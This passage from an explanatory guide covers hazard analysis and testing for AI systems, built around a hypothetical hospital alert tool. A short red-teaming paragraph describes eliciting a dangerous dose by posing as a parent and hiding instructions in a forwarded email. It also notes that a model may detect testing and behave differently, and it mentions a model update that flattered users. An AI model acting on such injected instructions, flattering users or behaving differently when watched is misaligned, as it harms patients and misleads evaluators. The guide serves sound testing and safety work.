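The events are probably not independent. On a short-staffed night, nurses may both answer alerts late and skip routine checks. If the checks miss 60% of the patients for whom the alert has failed, the probability doubles to 16.8%. Even without the numbers, the tree shows that missed routine checks are part of every route to the harm. Anything that makes nurses check patients less often, including the tool itself, is therefore dangerous.

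Analysts often combine fault trees with another method. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found 11 studies that used fault trees, nine of which combined them with FMEA.

### HAZOP guide words

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP to study what could go wrong in a plant's pipes and vessels. A HAZOP team needs a diagram of what flows where and a statement of how each flow should behave. It then combines each flow with each guide word on a list and asks whether the resulting deviation could happen, what would cause it, and what would follow.

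The company could apply the method to the data that reaches its tool. The intention might be that the laboratory sends each patient's blood result once, within two hours, with the correct unit.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The result never arrives | The tool treats it as normal and raises no alert |
| Late | The result arrives after six hours | The score describes the patient's condition that morning |
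| More | The same result arrives twice | The tool reads the copy as a new test and shows a worsening patient as stable |
| Part of | The number arrives without its unit | The tool calculates a score that is far too high or too low |
| Other than | The laboratory sends another patient's result | The wrong patient gets the alert |

The team then records the existing safeguards and any further action for each row. The guide words help because they make engineers consider failures they may never have thought of, such as a duplicate result when the team reaches "more".

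HAZOP works best where people can state precisely what each part of the system is meant to do. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against using it to study AI agents that write code inside a company, partly because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear purpose. A laboratory feed has such steps, but an agent that chooses its own next step may not.

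HAZOP is also less suited to analysing how people react to an AI system. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, rate it as moderate at representing how people and AI interact, because it does not explicitly model feedback or trust. They rate STPA higher, though this is their own judgement in a paper that uses STPA.

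### STPA on the hospital tool

Nancy Leveson developed STPA from the idea that accidents often result from poor control of a system whose parts are all working. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for AI in a four-step guideline, which the company could follow for its tool.

**Losses and hazards.** The team lists what the people involved cannot accept losing. For the hospital tool, the losses might be:

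- L1: a patient dies or suffers an injury that earlier treatment would have prevented.
- L2: staff lose time that other patients need.
- L3: patients lose their privacy.
- L4: staff lose confidence in the tool and ignore it.

It then describes the conditions that could lead to these losses. One hazard is that a patient deteriorates while nobody who could help knows about it (L1). Another is that staff attend to stable patients while a sicker one waits (L1 and L2).

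The team draws a diagram of the **control structure**, which shows who or what can direct whom and what information comes back. The table gives a simple version.

| Controller | Actions | Information it receives | Assumption behind its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Alerts the nurse | Vital signs and blood results | A missing result is normal |
| Nurse | Checks patients and calls the doctor | Alerts, vital signs and the patient's appearance | A patient without an alert is probably safe |
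| Doctor | Orders tests and treatment | The nurse's calls and test results | The nurse will call about anything urgent |

The last column matters because, as Dobbe explains, Leveson found that accidents often happen when a controller's picture of the situation is wrong. The structure also depends on hospital policy. Rismani and colleagues point out that if a hospital requires doctors to follow an alert, the tool in effect controls the doctor, even if its makers describe it as advisory.

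**Unsafe actions.** An action can be unsafe in four ways, and the team considers each of them for every action in the diagram.

| | Tool alerts the nurse | Nurse makes extra checks on a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Not done when needed | The tool raises no alert for a deteriorating patient | The nurse makes no extra checks because there is no alert |
| Done when harmful, or done wrongly | An alert for a stable patient draws the nurse away from a sicker one | The nurse repeatedly checks a stable patient while another gets worse |
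| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The alert arrives after the patient has collapsed | The nurse finishes giving out medicines first |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The alert disappears before anyone reads it | The nurse stops when the alert clears, although the patient is still ill |

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the team explains how each unsafe action could happen. A bad prediction is only one possible cause. In both scenarios below, the model performs exactly as it did in the held-out test.

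### Two ways to harm a patient with a working model

In the first scenario, nurses come to trust the absence of an alert. Out of 1,000 patients, the tool misses ten who are deteriorating, as its makers expected. Before the tool, routine checks would have found seven of those ten. After a few quiet months, busy nurses start to postpone checks on patients without alerts, and they find only four. Three more patients go unnoticed, even though the model's measured performance has not changed.

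The requirement could be that nurses check patients who have no alert as promptly as they did before the tool arrived. To test this, the company would compare the share of routine checks done on time before and during a trial. The tool would fail if that share dropped by more than two percentage points on any ward. The company could also replace the reassuring green light on the screen with the time each patient's next check is due.

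In the second scenario, the tool raises a correct alert at 3 a.m. and the nurse confirms that the patient is getting worse. The nurse pages the doctor, who is busy with an emergency on another floor. The nurse believes that the doctor has seen the message. The doctor has not seen it and, unaware of any page, assumes that there are no problems on the ward. The system does not alert either of them to the other's mistake.

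Here the requirement could be that the system pages a second doctor if no doctor accepts a page within ten minutes. Staff could test this by sending 20 practice pages at each hospital, spread over day and night, with the first doctor's pager switched off. Every page would have to reach the second doctor within 11 minutes. These limits are invented, and doctors and nurses would have to agree on the real ones, but anyone could tell whether the system had met them.

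Rismani and colleagues found a similar problem when they analysed a tool under development in the Netherlands that predicts blood infections in premature babies. They argue that a baby could die because a doctor misread or overtrusted an alert, even if an audit of the tool's accuracy or fairness found nothing wrong.

The analysis of the infection tool also covered the training data. One hazard was that the records might contain measurements taken only because a doctor already suspected an infection. This is the same problem as the lactate test that reveals a doctor's worry. The analysts identified it by considering how the data had been collected.

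### Khlaaf's objection to FMEA

Khlaaf argues that AI researchers have borrowed FMEA without considering what it was meant for. Hardware engineers use it for parts that fail at random. They can measure how often these parts fail, for instance as the average time between failures, and base the occurrence score on that. A flawed design has no comparable failure rate of its own. For example, how often the hospital tool's rule about missing results causes an error depends on the patients and the laboratory.

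FMEA also examines one part at a time, so it can miss harm that arises from interactions between parts that each work correctly. Khlaaf would reserve it for hardware components, as part of a wider assessment of the whole system. Khlaaf suggests that the term "software FMEA" may have added to the confusion, because it typically refers to work on low-level devices such as programmable controllers.

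The objection is strong against the occurrence score but weaker against the rest of the method. A team can ask how a step could go wrong, what would follow and who would notice without knowing a failure rate. For example, it could list the design flaw "the label records transfers to intensive care instead of deterioration" as a failure of the data-collection step.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes AI-FMEA, an adapted version of failure mode and effects analysis. It covers failures in data, models, software tools, organisations and staff behaviour, and links each failure to its causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that could limit it. Its examples include a changed connection between two programs and confusion about whom to tell when something goes wrong. It adds planning failures for agents and communication failures for groups of agents.

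Recording a signal is better than guessing a detection score, because engineers can deliberately cause the failure and check whether the signal appears. But a team filling in a table of failures may still overlook harm that occurs without a failure, such as when a nurse trusts an accurate tool too much. A company that uses an adapted FMEA should therefore also analyse how people and software interact.

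### The AI Hazard Management process

Schnitzer and colleagues built a process around their list of 24 root causes. At each stage of a project, from planning to maintenance, the team would:

1. Select the causes that can arise at that stage, and record why it has ruled any of them out.
2. Choose a measure and an acceptable limit for each remaining cause, or rely on a second person's review if no measure exists.
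3. Correct any cause that exceeds its limit, then measure again, because correcting one problem can make another worse.

The team repeats these steps until it has met every limit or concludes that it can't. If it concludes that it can't, it must warn the developers and add other safeguards. Either way, it keeps a record that an auditor can follow.

The power-grid system in their simulated trial is a neural network that reads voltage and current, and alerts a person who decides what to do. The electrical faults it looks for can start wildfires and are hard even for specialists to identify. The researchers interviewed the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions, and the paper works through four of the 24 causes:

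- **Discriminatory data:** the team ruled this out because the network uses only electrical measurements.
- **Sensitivity to noise:** the plan was to test the network on data with simulated disturbances, retrain it if performance fell too far, and check that retraining had not reduced its overall accuracy.
- **Too little information for users:** a dashboard would show operators the data behind each alarm.
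- **Changing data:** the team would regularly compare live data with the training data, since grids differ in size and climate.

The trial showed that people who knew the project could follow the framework's steps and produce sensible plans, but this does not establish the paper's conclusion that the framework was effective. The noise problem was hypothetical, the paper reports no measured improvement, and nobody applied another method to the same network for comparison. The four hours of interviews also do not include the time that testing and retraining would take.

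A checklist of causes is quick to use and helps a team remember known problems, but it is less helpful for working out how a problem would reach a patient. The company could use the checklist to examine its data and model, and STPA to examine what happens on the ward.

### What studies on AI systems have found

Recent studies have mostly used STPA. Besides the infection tool, Rismani and colleagues analysed an automated insulin pump and software that generates images from text. They concluded that the main steps work for AI, but that analysts also need to consider how a system may change after retraining or when people find new uses for it. In earlier work on image generators, they found STPA better than FMEA at revealing hazards that come from how a company organises its work or builds a model into a product.

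Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses agents to write code. Working from public documents, they found safety duties that no named person or team appeared to hold. They also found that slow monitoring could make an otherwise sound safeguard useless, and that safeguards could weaken gradually through ordinary daily variation. Tests of the model alone would not reveal these problems. Because the company was generic, the findings do not show that any real developer has these problems.

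In a study of doctors using AI to make diagnoses, Hagiwara and colleagues identified the hazards that doctors may rely on the system too much or may reject it when it is right. One constraint they derived is that a clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the system, which nobody could test as written. They develop it into guidelines for the design of the screen, but a hospital would still have to decide how much reliance is too much.

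Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. That is plausible, and the other studies contain likely examples. But these researchers chose STPA because they expected it to help, and they mostly judged the results themselves. A stronger test would give separate teams different methods and count how many of the system's later failures each team had predicted.

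### How far analysts agree

Two careful teams could produce different lists of hazards for the same system. Carlucci and colleagues expect this, because analysts have to decide which losses matter, where the system ends and who counts as a controller. They did not measure how much the results would vary. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and then compare their lists.

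When two teams each list ways the system could cause harm, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many scenarios both have missed. If one team finds 20 scenarios and the other finds 16, with 12 in common, they have found 24 between them. The calculation ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations gives a total of 20 × 16 ÷ 12, or about 27, which leaves about three undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find, whereas people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

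### Cost and usability

The best-documented example of how much work STPA takes comes from outside AI. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that is right, the effort was small compared with the benefit, although the importance of a defect is easier to recognise after an incident than before.

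An analysis also takes time from people who know the system. For the insulin pump, Rismani's team met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, it held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* describes an STPA of radiotherapy equipment at a large public hospital. Four medical physicists led that work with a clinical team, mainly two more physicists and two radiation therapists.

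Many AI companies are not organised for hazard analysis. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports interviews with eight people who build complex systems, advise companies or teach. Only one described a formal process that the company tracked. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets, which were hard to keep up to date and made it difficult to trace a hazard to a change in the system. One interviewee introduced a new method at a company that liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. A consultant saw a client struggle to train its staff in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An instructor who taught fault trees saw no sign that students used them later.

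Some obstacles had little to do with the methods. Some organisations avoided looking for hazards because they feared being held responsible for what they found. One team left its designer out of the discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although a designer may know best how users will misread a screen.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* reports interviews with 30 practitioners who assessed the ethical and social risks of AI at six companies. They were more positive about the ideas than about their chances of using them. They liked having a structure to follow. FMEA seemed familiar to many, but they noticed that it did not prompt them to consider how people use a system. They valued STPA for starting with harm to people, but expected it to need more training and more cooperation between teams. One product manager said both methods were "so far from where our engineering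 culture is at". Several also doubted that either would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. These were first impressions, formed after an introduction of about five minutes to each method.

Language models can do some of the paperwork. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) suggests using them to organise the many documents that STPA produces, in which each requirement should trace back to a hazard and a loss. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models make writing an FMEA faster and suggest new failures, but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently. People therefore need to check the results.

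A company can also start small by applying STPA to the most serious losses first, as Mylius notes. For the hospital tool, the team could draw one diagram of a night shift with a nurse and a doctor who work nights. The team would have to revisit the diagram whenever the model, the screen or the staffing changed.

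## Choosing what to test

The company now has a register of assumptions and a list of hazards. To turn an entry into a test, the team chooses a population of cases to run the tool on, a measure to calculate from the results, and an acceptance criterion, which is the result it will require before release. It should set the criterion before running the test, because people who have seen a score of 71% can easily persuade themselves that 70% is enough.

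### From hazard to test

The table does this for three entries. The limits are invented, as they were in the register.

| Entry | Cases | Measure | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood results arrive within two hours, so a missing result seldom hides a sick patient | Held-out night-time records, from which the team deletes the latest blood results | Share of deteriorating patients who get neither an alert nor a "no score" warning | At most 20%, the share that the tool misses with complete records |
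| Transfer to intensive care is a fair stand-in for deterioration | Past records of 200 patients at each of the ten hospitals, which two doctors review without seeing the score | Share of patients the doctors judge to have deteriorated whom the tool flags | At least 75%, both for patients who were transferred and for those who never were |
| A lactate order means the same at every hospital, so the tool can safely learn from it | Pairs of records for stable patients that differ only in whether they include a normal lactate result | Share of patients for whom the extra result triggers an alert | At most 1% |

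A tool could pass the first test by displaying "no score" for every patient, so the team needs a second limit, such as "no score" for at most 5% of patients in ordinary use. In the second test, 200 patients per hospital will include only about ten who deteriorated, so the team would have to pool the hospitals or calculate how many more cases it needs.

The team should cross-reference each test with the entry it comes from. If a hospital changes its laboratory software, the team can then look up which tests to repeat. It can also see which hazards have no test. OpenAI, for instance, had no test for flattery when it released an update of GPT-4o in April 2025. A test that matches no entry may be unnecessary, or it may depend on an assumption that nobody wrote down. Records alone are not enough to test some entries. For example, only a trial on live wards can show whether nurses postpone their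 checks when they see no alert.

### Models that tie on one test and differ on another

Good results on held-out records would not justify skipping the lactate test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training usually begins from random values and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. The researchers trained the same model on the same data several times with different seeds and compared the results.

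A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data. These models may have learned different rules. One version of the hospital tool might rely on blood pressure and another on lactate orders, and both could score 80% at the original two hospitals.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

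In another experiment, closer to the hospital tool, the researchers trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours, using records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The models covered three network designs, with five random seeds each, and on held-out records all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that rewards finding true cases without raising false alarms. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. The scores fell and spread further apart, although a model that had learned only about kidneys should have made nearly the same predictions as before.

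The researchers compared two of these models that differed only in their seed. One reacted far more strongly to the changes than the other, and most of the decisions that flipped in one model were for different patients or times than those that flipped in the other. The changes were an imperfect test because kidney function varies somewhat over the day and the deleted blood tests contain some medical information. But in a preliminary experiment, a model trained without any time stamps did just as well on held-out records, so the models did not need the time of day to perform as well as they did.

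These experiments and the models they used are now old. The study's language model was BERT, which has 340 million parameters and is tiny by today's standards. The team trained it from scratch five times and adapted each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the models differed much more in how closely their guesses followed the share of women in each profession, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.51.

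Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) later supported the general point in *Predicting is not Understanding*, where they trained models to rely on different features of the same data. Three of their models gave the same answers to most questions about a set of photographs while relying on different parts of the picture. They conclude that held-out performance cannot identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data unless developers add assumptions. It is less certain how much the seed matters for the largest current language models, because repeating the experiment would mean training such a model several times, which would be extremely expensive. Developers can more easily compare several adapted versions of one model.

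A stress-test result therefore applies to only one trained model. If the company retrains the tool, it has to repeat the tests, even if the design and the held-out score have not changed. It could also train ten versions and keep the one that depends least on lactate orders, but it would then need fresh cases to check that version, since the best of ten will have done well partly by luck. One stress test also cannot replace the others. Among D'Amour's language models, success on one was usually a poor predictor of success on another.

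### The main kinds of test

**Subgroup results** can reveal a weakness that the average hides. The hospital tool catches 40 of 50 deteriorating patients. Suppose it catches 36 of the 40 patients under 80 years old (90%) but only four of the ten older ones (40%). However, results for small groups are noisy. When D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a skin-disease classifier, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. Chance could largely explain the extra variation for one type with 437 images, but less easily for another with 798.

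A **stress test** uses cases chosen to expose one suspected weakness in a model, such as photographs from a camera absent from its training data. It can show that the weakness exists and how bad it is, but not how often the system will fail in ordinary use, because the cases are deliberately unusual.

**Behavioural test suites** break a broad ability into small, checkable behaviours. The best-known example for language is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted from software engineering. It combines a list of language abilities with three types of test, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes. For a model that sorts patients' messages by urgency, they might be:

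- **Minimum functionality:** simple cases that the model must get right, such as marking "I have crushing chest pain" as urgent.
- **Invariance:** changes that should make no difference, such as a spelling mistake or a different surname.
- **Directional expectation:** changes that should move the answer in a known direction, such as adding "and I can't breathe".

In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A team that had already extensively tested its commercial model for judging the tone of text also found new bugs. The study counted bugs but did not measure whether fixing them prevented failures in use.

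CheckList's last two types are examples of **metamorphic tests**, in which a known change to the input should have a known effect on the output. They are useful when nobody knows the right answer. A tester may not know the ideal steering angle for a photograph of a road, but can expect it to stay about the same if software adds light rain to the picture. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two tools for testing driving models, DeepTest and DeepRoad, that work this way. The company could convert a blood result to a different unit, label it correctly and check that the score stays the same. But a model that ignored blood results would also pass that test, so the team also needs cases where the score should change.

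**Tests of combined components** look for faults in how the parts work together, such as the interference that Uber feared between its test car's two radars. A medical AI company could send an invented patient's results from the laboratory's computer to a nurse's pager. This might reveal missing units of measurement, duplicate results or delays that would not show up if the company tested only the model on tidy records. When a combined test fails, engineers may struggle to find the cause, so they should also test the parts separately.

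In **red teaming**, people try to make the system fail, often with the help of other software. For a model that answers patients' messages, a red team might pose as a worried parent to get it to recommend a dangerous dose, or hide instructions in a forwarded email. Red teaming can uncover unlisted hazards, which the team can then add to its register. The results depend heavily on how skilled the testers are and how much time they have, so finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, particularly if the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

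### How data leakage inflates a score

A test can also be too easy because of data leakage, which occurs when a model learns from information that it will not have in real use or that gives away the answer. Held-out records usually contain the same information, so the model scores higher on the test than it would in practice.

Suppose that staff at the original hospitals enter a special code whenever they move a patient to intensive care, and that the code ends up in the records the tool learns from. Of the 50 deteriorating patients, 20 have the code. The tool catches all 20 of them and 20 of the other 30, which gives the reported 80%. On a live ward, the code would not yet exist when the tool had to make its prediction. If the tool then caught the same share of all deteriorating patients as it did of those without the code, the true figure would be about 67%.

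Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how powerful such clues can be. Hospitals use standard diagnosis codes for billing and finalise them only after a patient leaves. The researchers used simple models to predict from these codes alone which patients had died in hospital. On held-out records from a Boston hospital, the best model achieved an AUROC of 0.976. The strongest clues included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, and a prediction based on these is of little use to a doctor who already knows about them.

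Ramadan and colleagues then examined 100 prediction studies that used this hospital's public database or an earlier version of it. Ninety-two predicted something that happened during the same hospital stay, and 37 of those used diagnosis codes from that stay, even though the databases' documentation warns against it. The researchers did not recalculate the 37 studies' results, so it is unknown how much the codes inflated them.

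Leakage also affects other fields. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) found 20 papers, from 17 fields, that documented errors affecting 329 studies. Leakage appeared in all 17 fields. *Label leakage unmasked* describes an extreme form in autism screening, where some models received the answers to a questionnaire whose total score defined the label, so they only had to learn how to add up the score.

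To prevent leakage, Ramadan and colleagues recommend that developers set the moment of prediction in advance and use only data that the record system had stored by then. The time printed on a blood test may be when a nurse took the sample instead of when the result arrived. The company could rebuild each old record as it stood at the moment of prediction and run the tool on it. It should also put all of a patient's stays in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the model may recognise the patient. When a result looks surprisingly good, the team could remove the most influential inputs one at a time and ask a nurse when each becomes available.

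### Why coverage is hard to define

Software engineers often measure how much of a program their tests have run, because a test can't find a fault in a line of code it never runs. This measure, called code coverage, helps identify neglected parts of the program, though it doesn't guarantee quality. A neural network has no comparable lines or branches for each decision. Nearly every input goes through the same arithmetic with different numbers.

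*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed a substitute called neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the small units of calculation in a network, and it counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a threshold *t*. For a set of tests *T* and a network with a set of neurons *N*,

coverage = (number of neurons with output above *t* for some input in *T*) ÷ (number of neurons in *N*)

Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates, depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75. Activating a neuron also does not correspond to checking a requirement.

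Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage produced better tests. They generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks that recognised images or steered cars. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive link between coverage and finding defects, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. The defects were images altered to fool the network, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes. Dong, Liu and colleagues also found that raising coverage did not make networks more robust (*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). Coverage may not explain the early successes. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that those tests found faults because their designers were searching for inputs that fool networks.

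Newer measures also have problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading one, which uses the spread of neurons' outputs. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set includes every test in the smaller one. The measure's inventors tried to solve this by ignoring any test that lowers the total, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Running the two milder tests first gives 62.5, while running them last gives 100. The measure also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

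*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven coverage measures on five language models. Inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise. The measures were better at detecting variety, correctly reflecting in 30 of 33 settings whether a test set covered more categories. A low score might therefore indicate that a team's tests are too alike, but a high score is poor evidence that the tests will find faults.

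The company could instead count the real-world conditions its tests cover. Ten hospitals, three shifts, four age groups, two sexes, and complete or missing blood results make 480 combinations. A test set of 1,000 patients would have about two patients for each. Since only 50 of the 1,000 deteriorate, most combinations would have no deteriorating patient. The team therefore has to use its hazard analysis to choose the combinations that matter, such as older patients with missing results at night, and collect extra cases for those. The share of hazards that have a test is a cruder measure than neuron coverage, but people can understand and challenge it.

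### Whether a test measures what its name says

If the company has tested its tool only on transfers to intensive care but reports that it "detects deterioration", the company is claiming more than it has tested. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the thing, or construct, that people use it to draw conclusions about. The problem is greater for language models, whose developers publish scores for "reasoning", "bias" and "safety" on standard sets of tasks called benchmarks.

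Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed these benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from recent years up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model helped screen out irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts then chose 445 benchmark papers and answered 21 questions about each one's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

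Almost every paper in the review had a weakness. About 78% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Most papers had one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall picture. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

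Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who design benchmarks:

1. Define the ability precisely, including what the benchmark leaves out.
2. Separate it from other skills, such as following a strict answer format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the ability.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Check whether models have already seen the questions in training, and keep some questions secret.
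6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the wrong answers to find out what caused them.
8. Justify the link between the score and the claim.

They apply these to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and consider it a generally valid test of that subject. It is less convincing as a test of "logical reasoning", since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Language models have done markedly worse on new problems of the same type, which suggests that some had been trained on the originals, a form of data leakage.

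*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning or knowledge, mostly did, but benchmarks for different abilities produced rankings that were almost as similar. Benchmarks labelled with the same safety topic, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models differently. A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared topic did.

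The bias benchmark BBQ seemed to be mislabelled, because its accuracy scores ranked models more as reasoning benchmarks do than as other bias benchmarks do. It asks about ambiguous situations, such as which of two people, a man and a woman, is strong when the text says only that both go to the gym. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. This matters because companies often report accuracy on BBQ as their only bias result for new commercial models. Desai and colleagues caution that disagreement between safety benchmarks does not prove that the benchmarks are badly made, because "bias" may cover several different things.

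The scoring method can matter as much as the questions. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran 13 open models on the questions from five benchmarks of harmful answers, then scored the answers with all five benchmarks' methods. Each method uses another language model as a judge. One benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, rated about 97% of the answers to its own questions unsafe. A method that counted answers as unsafe only if they contained specific harmful details rated 12% of the same answers unsafe.

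Changing the scoring method generally affected the results more than changing the questions, though the researchers call this suggestive because they had only 13 models. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank. The ranks of those in the middle varied more, and one model adapted for finance ranged across nine of the 13 places. The benchmarks agreed fairly well about concrete harms such as fraud, but not about privacy or hate, which depend more on context.

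Many benchmarks also leave out context. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of about 210 safety benchmarks, found that 68% test only isolated exchanges of one question and one answer. But a patient who writes to a hospital may not mention the most important symptom until the fourth message. A company choosing a model to answer patients' messages could use published benchmarks to rule out the worst candidates. To choose among the rest, it would do better to test them on long conversations based on its own list of hazards, and have doctors score a sample to check the automatic judge's scores.

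## Deciding how many tests are enough

The number of test cases the company needs depends on how rare a failure must be for the company to accept the risk. One failure on its list is attaching a patient's blood results to someone else's record. Suppose the team sends 300 patients' results through the hospitals' connections and every result reaches the right record. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure can easily not occur in 300 cases.

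### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that any one case fails, and assume that the cases are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that *n* cases all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to one in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

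*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if a test of n cases finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. After 300 cases with no mixed-up records, the upper limit is 1%, or 1,000 mixed-up records in every 100,000 patients. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 cases with no mixed-up records.

This result is usually called a 95% confidence limit, which is easy to misread. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean run would happen at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the company knew before the test.

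Only cases in which the failure could have happened count towards *n*. If the team is worried that deteriorating patients might get no score, it needs 300 deteriorating patients for a limit of 1%. Since one patient in twenty deteriorates, the team must collect about 6,000 records.

A test that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. If the tool's true failure rate were 0.5%, half the limit, it would get through 300 cases without a failure only 22% of the time. The team can make it less likely that a good system is rejected by running more cases and allowing a few failures.

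| Failures allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22% |
| 1 | 475 | 31% |
| 3 | 775 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,700 | 76% |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 300 cases with no failures but would extend the test to 475 after one failure to try to pass under the second row, a tool with a true failure rate of 1% has a 7.5% overall chance of passing instead of 5%. Each further extension raises that chance.

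### Error bars on ordinary scores

Many of the company's measures are rates that nobody expects to be zero, such as the 80% of deteriorating patients that the tool catches. For these, the standard error gives the typical size of the error due to chance:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The tool caught 40 of 50 deteriorating patients, or 80%, so the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points. The true rate is probably within two standard errors of the measured one, between about 69% and 91%.

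The earlier plan was to have doctors review 200 patients at each of the ten hospitals and require the tool to flag at least 75% of those who deteriorated. All ten hospitals together would supply about 100 such patients. If the tool caught 80 of them, the interval would run from 72% to 88%, so the company could not rule out a true rate below 75%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many cases. The company would need about 250 deteriorating patients, or 5,000 patients in all, for catching 80% to put the whole interval above 75%.

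A team can compare two models more precisely, with the same number of questions, by giving both models the same ones. Suppose one model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 830. If they answered different sets of questions, the margin of error on the three-point gap would be about 3.4 points, and the gap could be luck. If they answered the same questions and their results differed on only 50, the second model must have been right on 40 of those and the first on 10. The margin of error would then be about 1.4 points, making luck an unlikely explanation. Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed made such calculations.

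### When test cases resemble each other

The formulas above assume independent cases, but patients on the same ward share nurses, equipment and a laboratory. If a faulty monitor gives one patient a wrong score, it may well do the same to the patient in the next bed. A hundred cases from one ward therefore contain less information than a hundred cases from a hundred wards.

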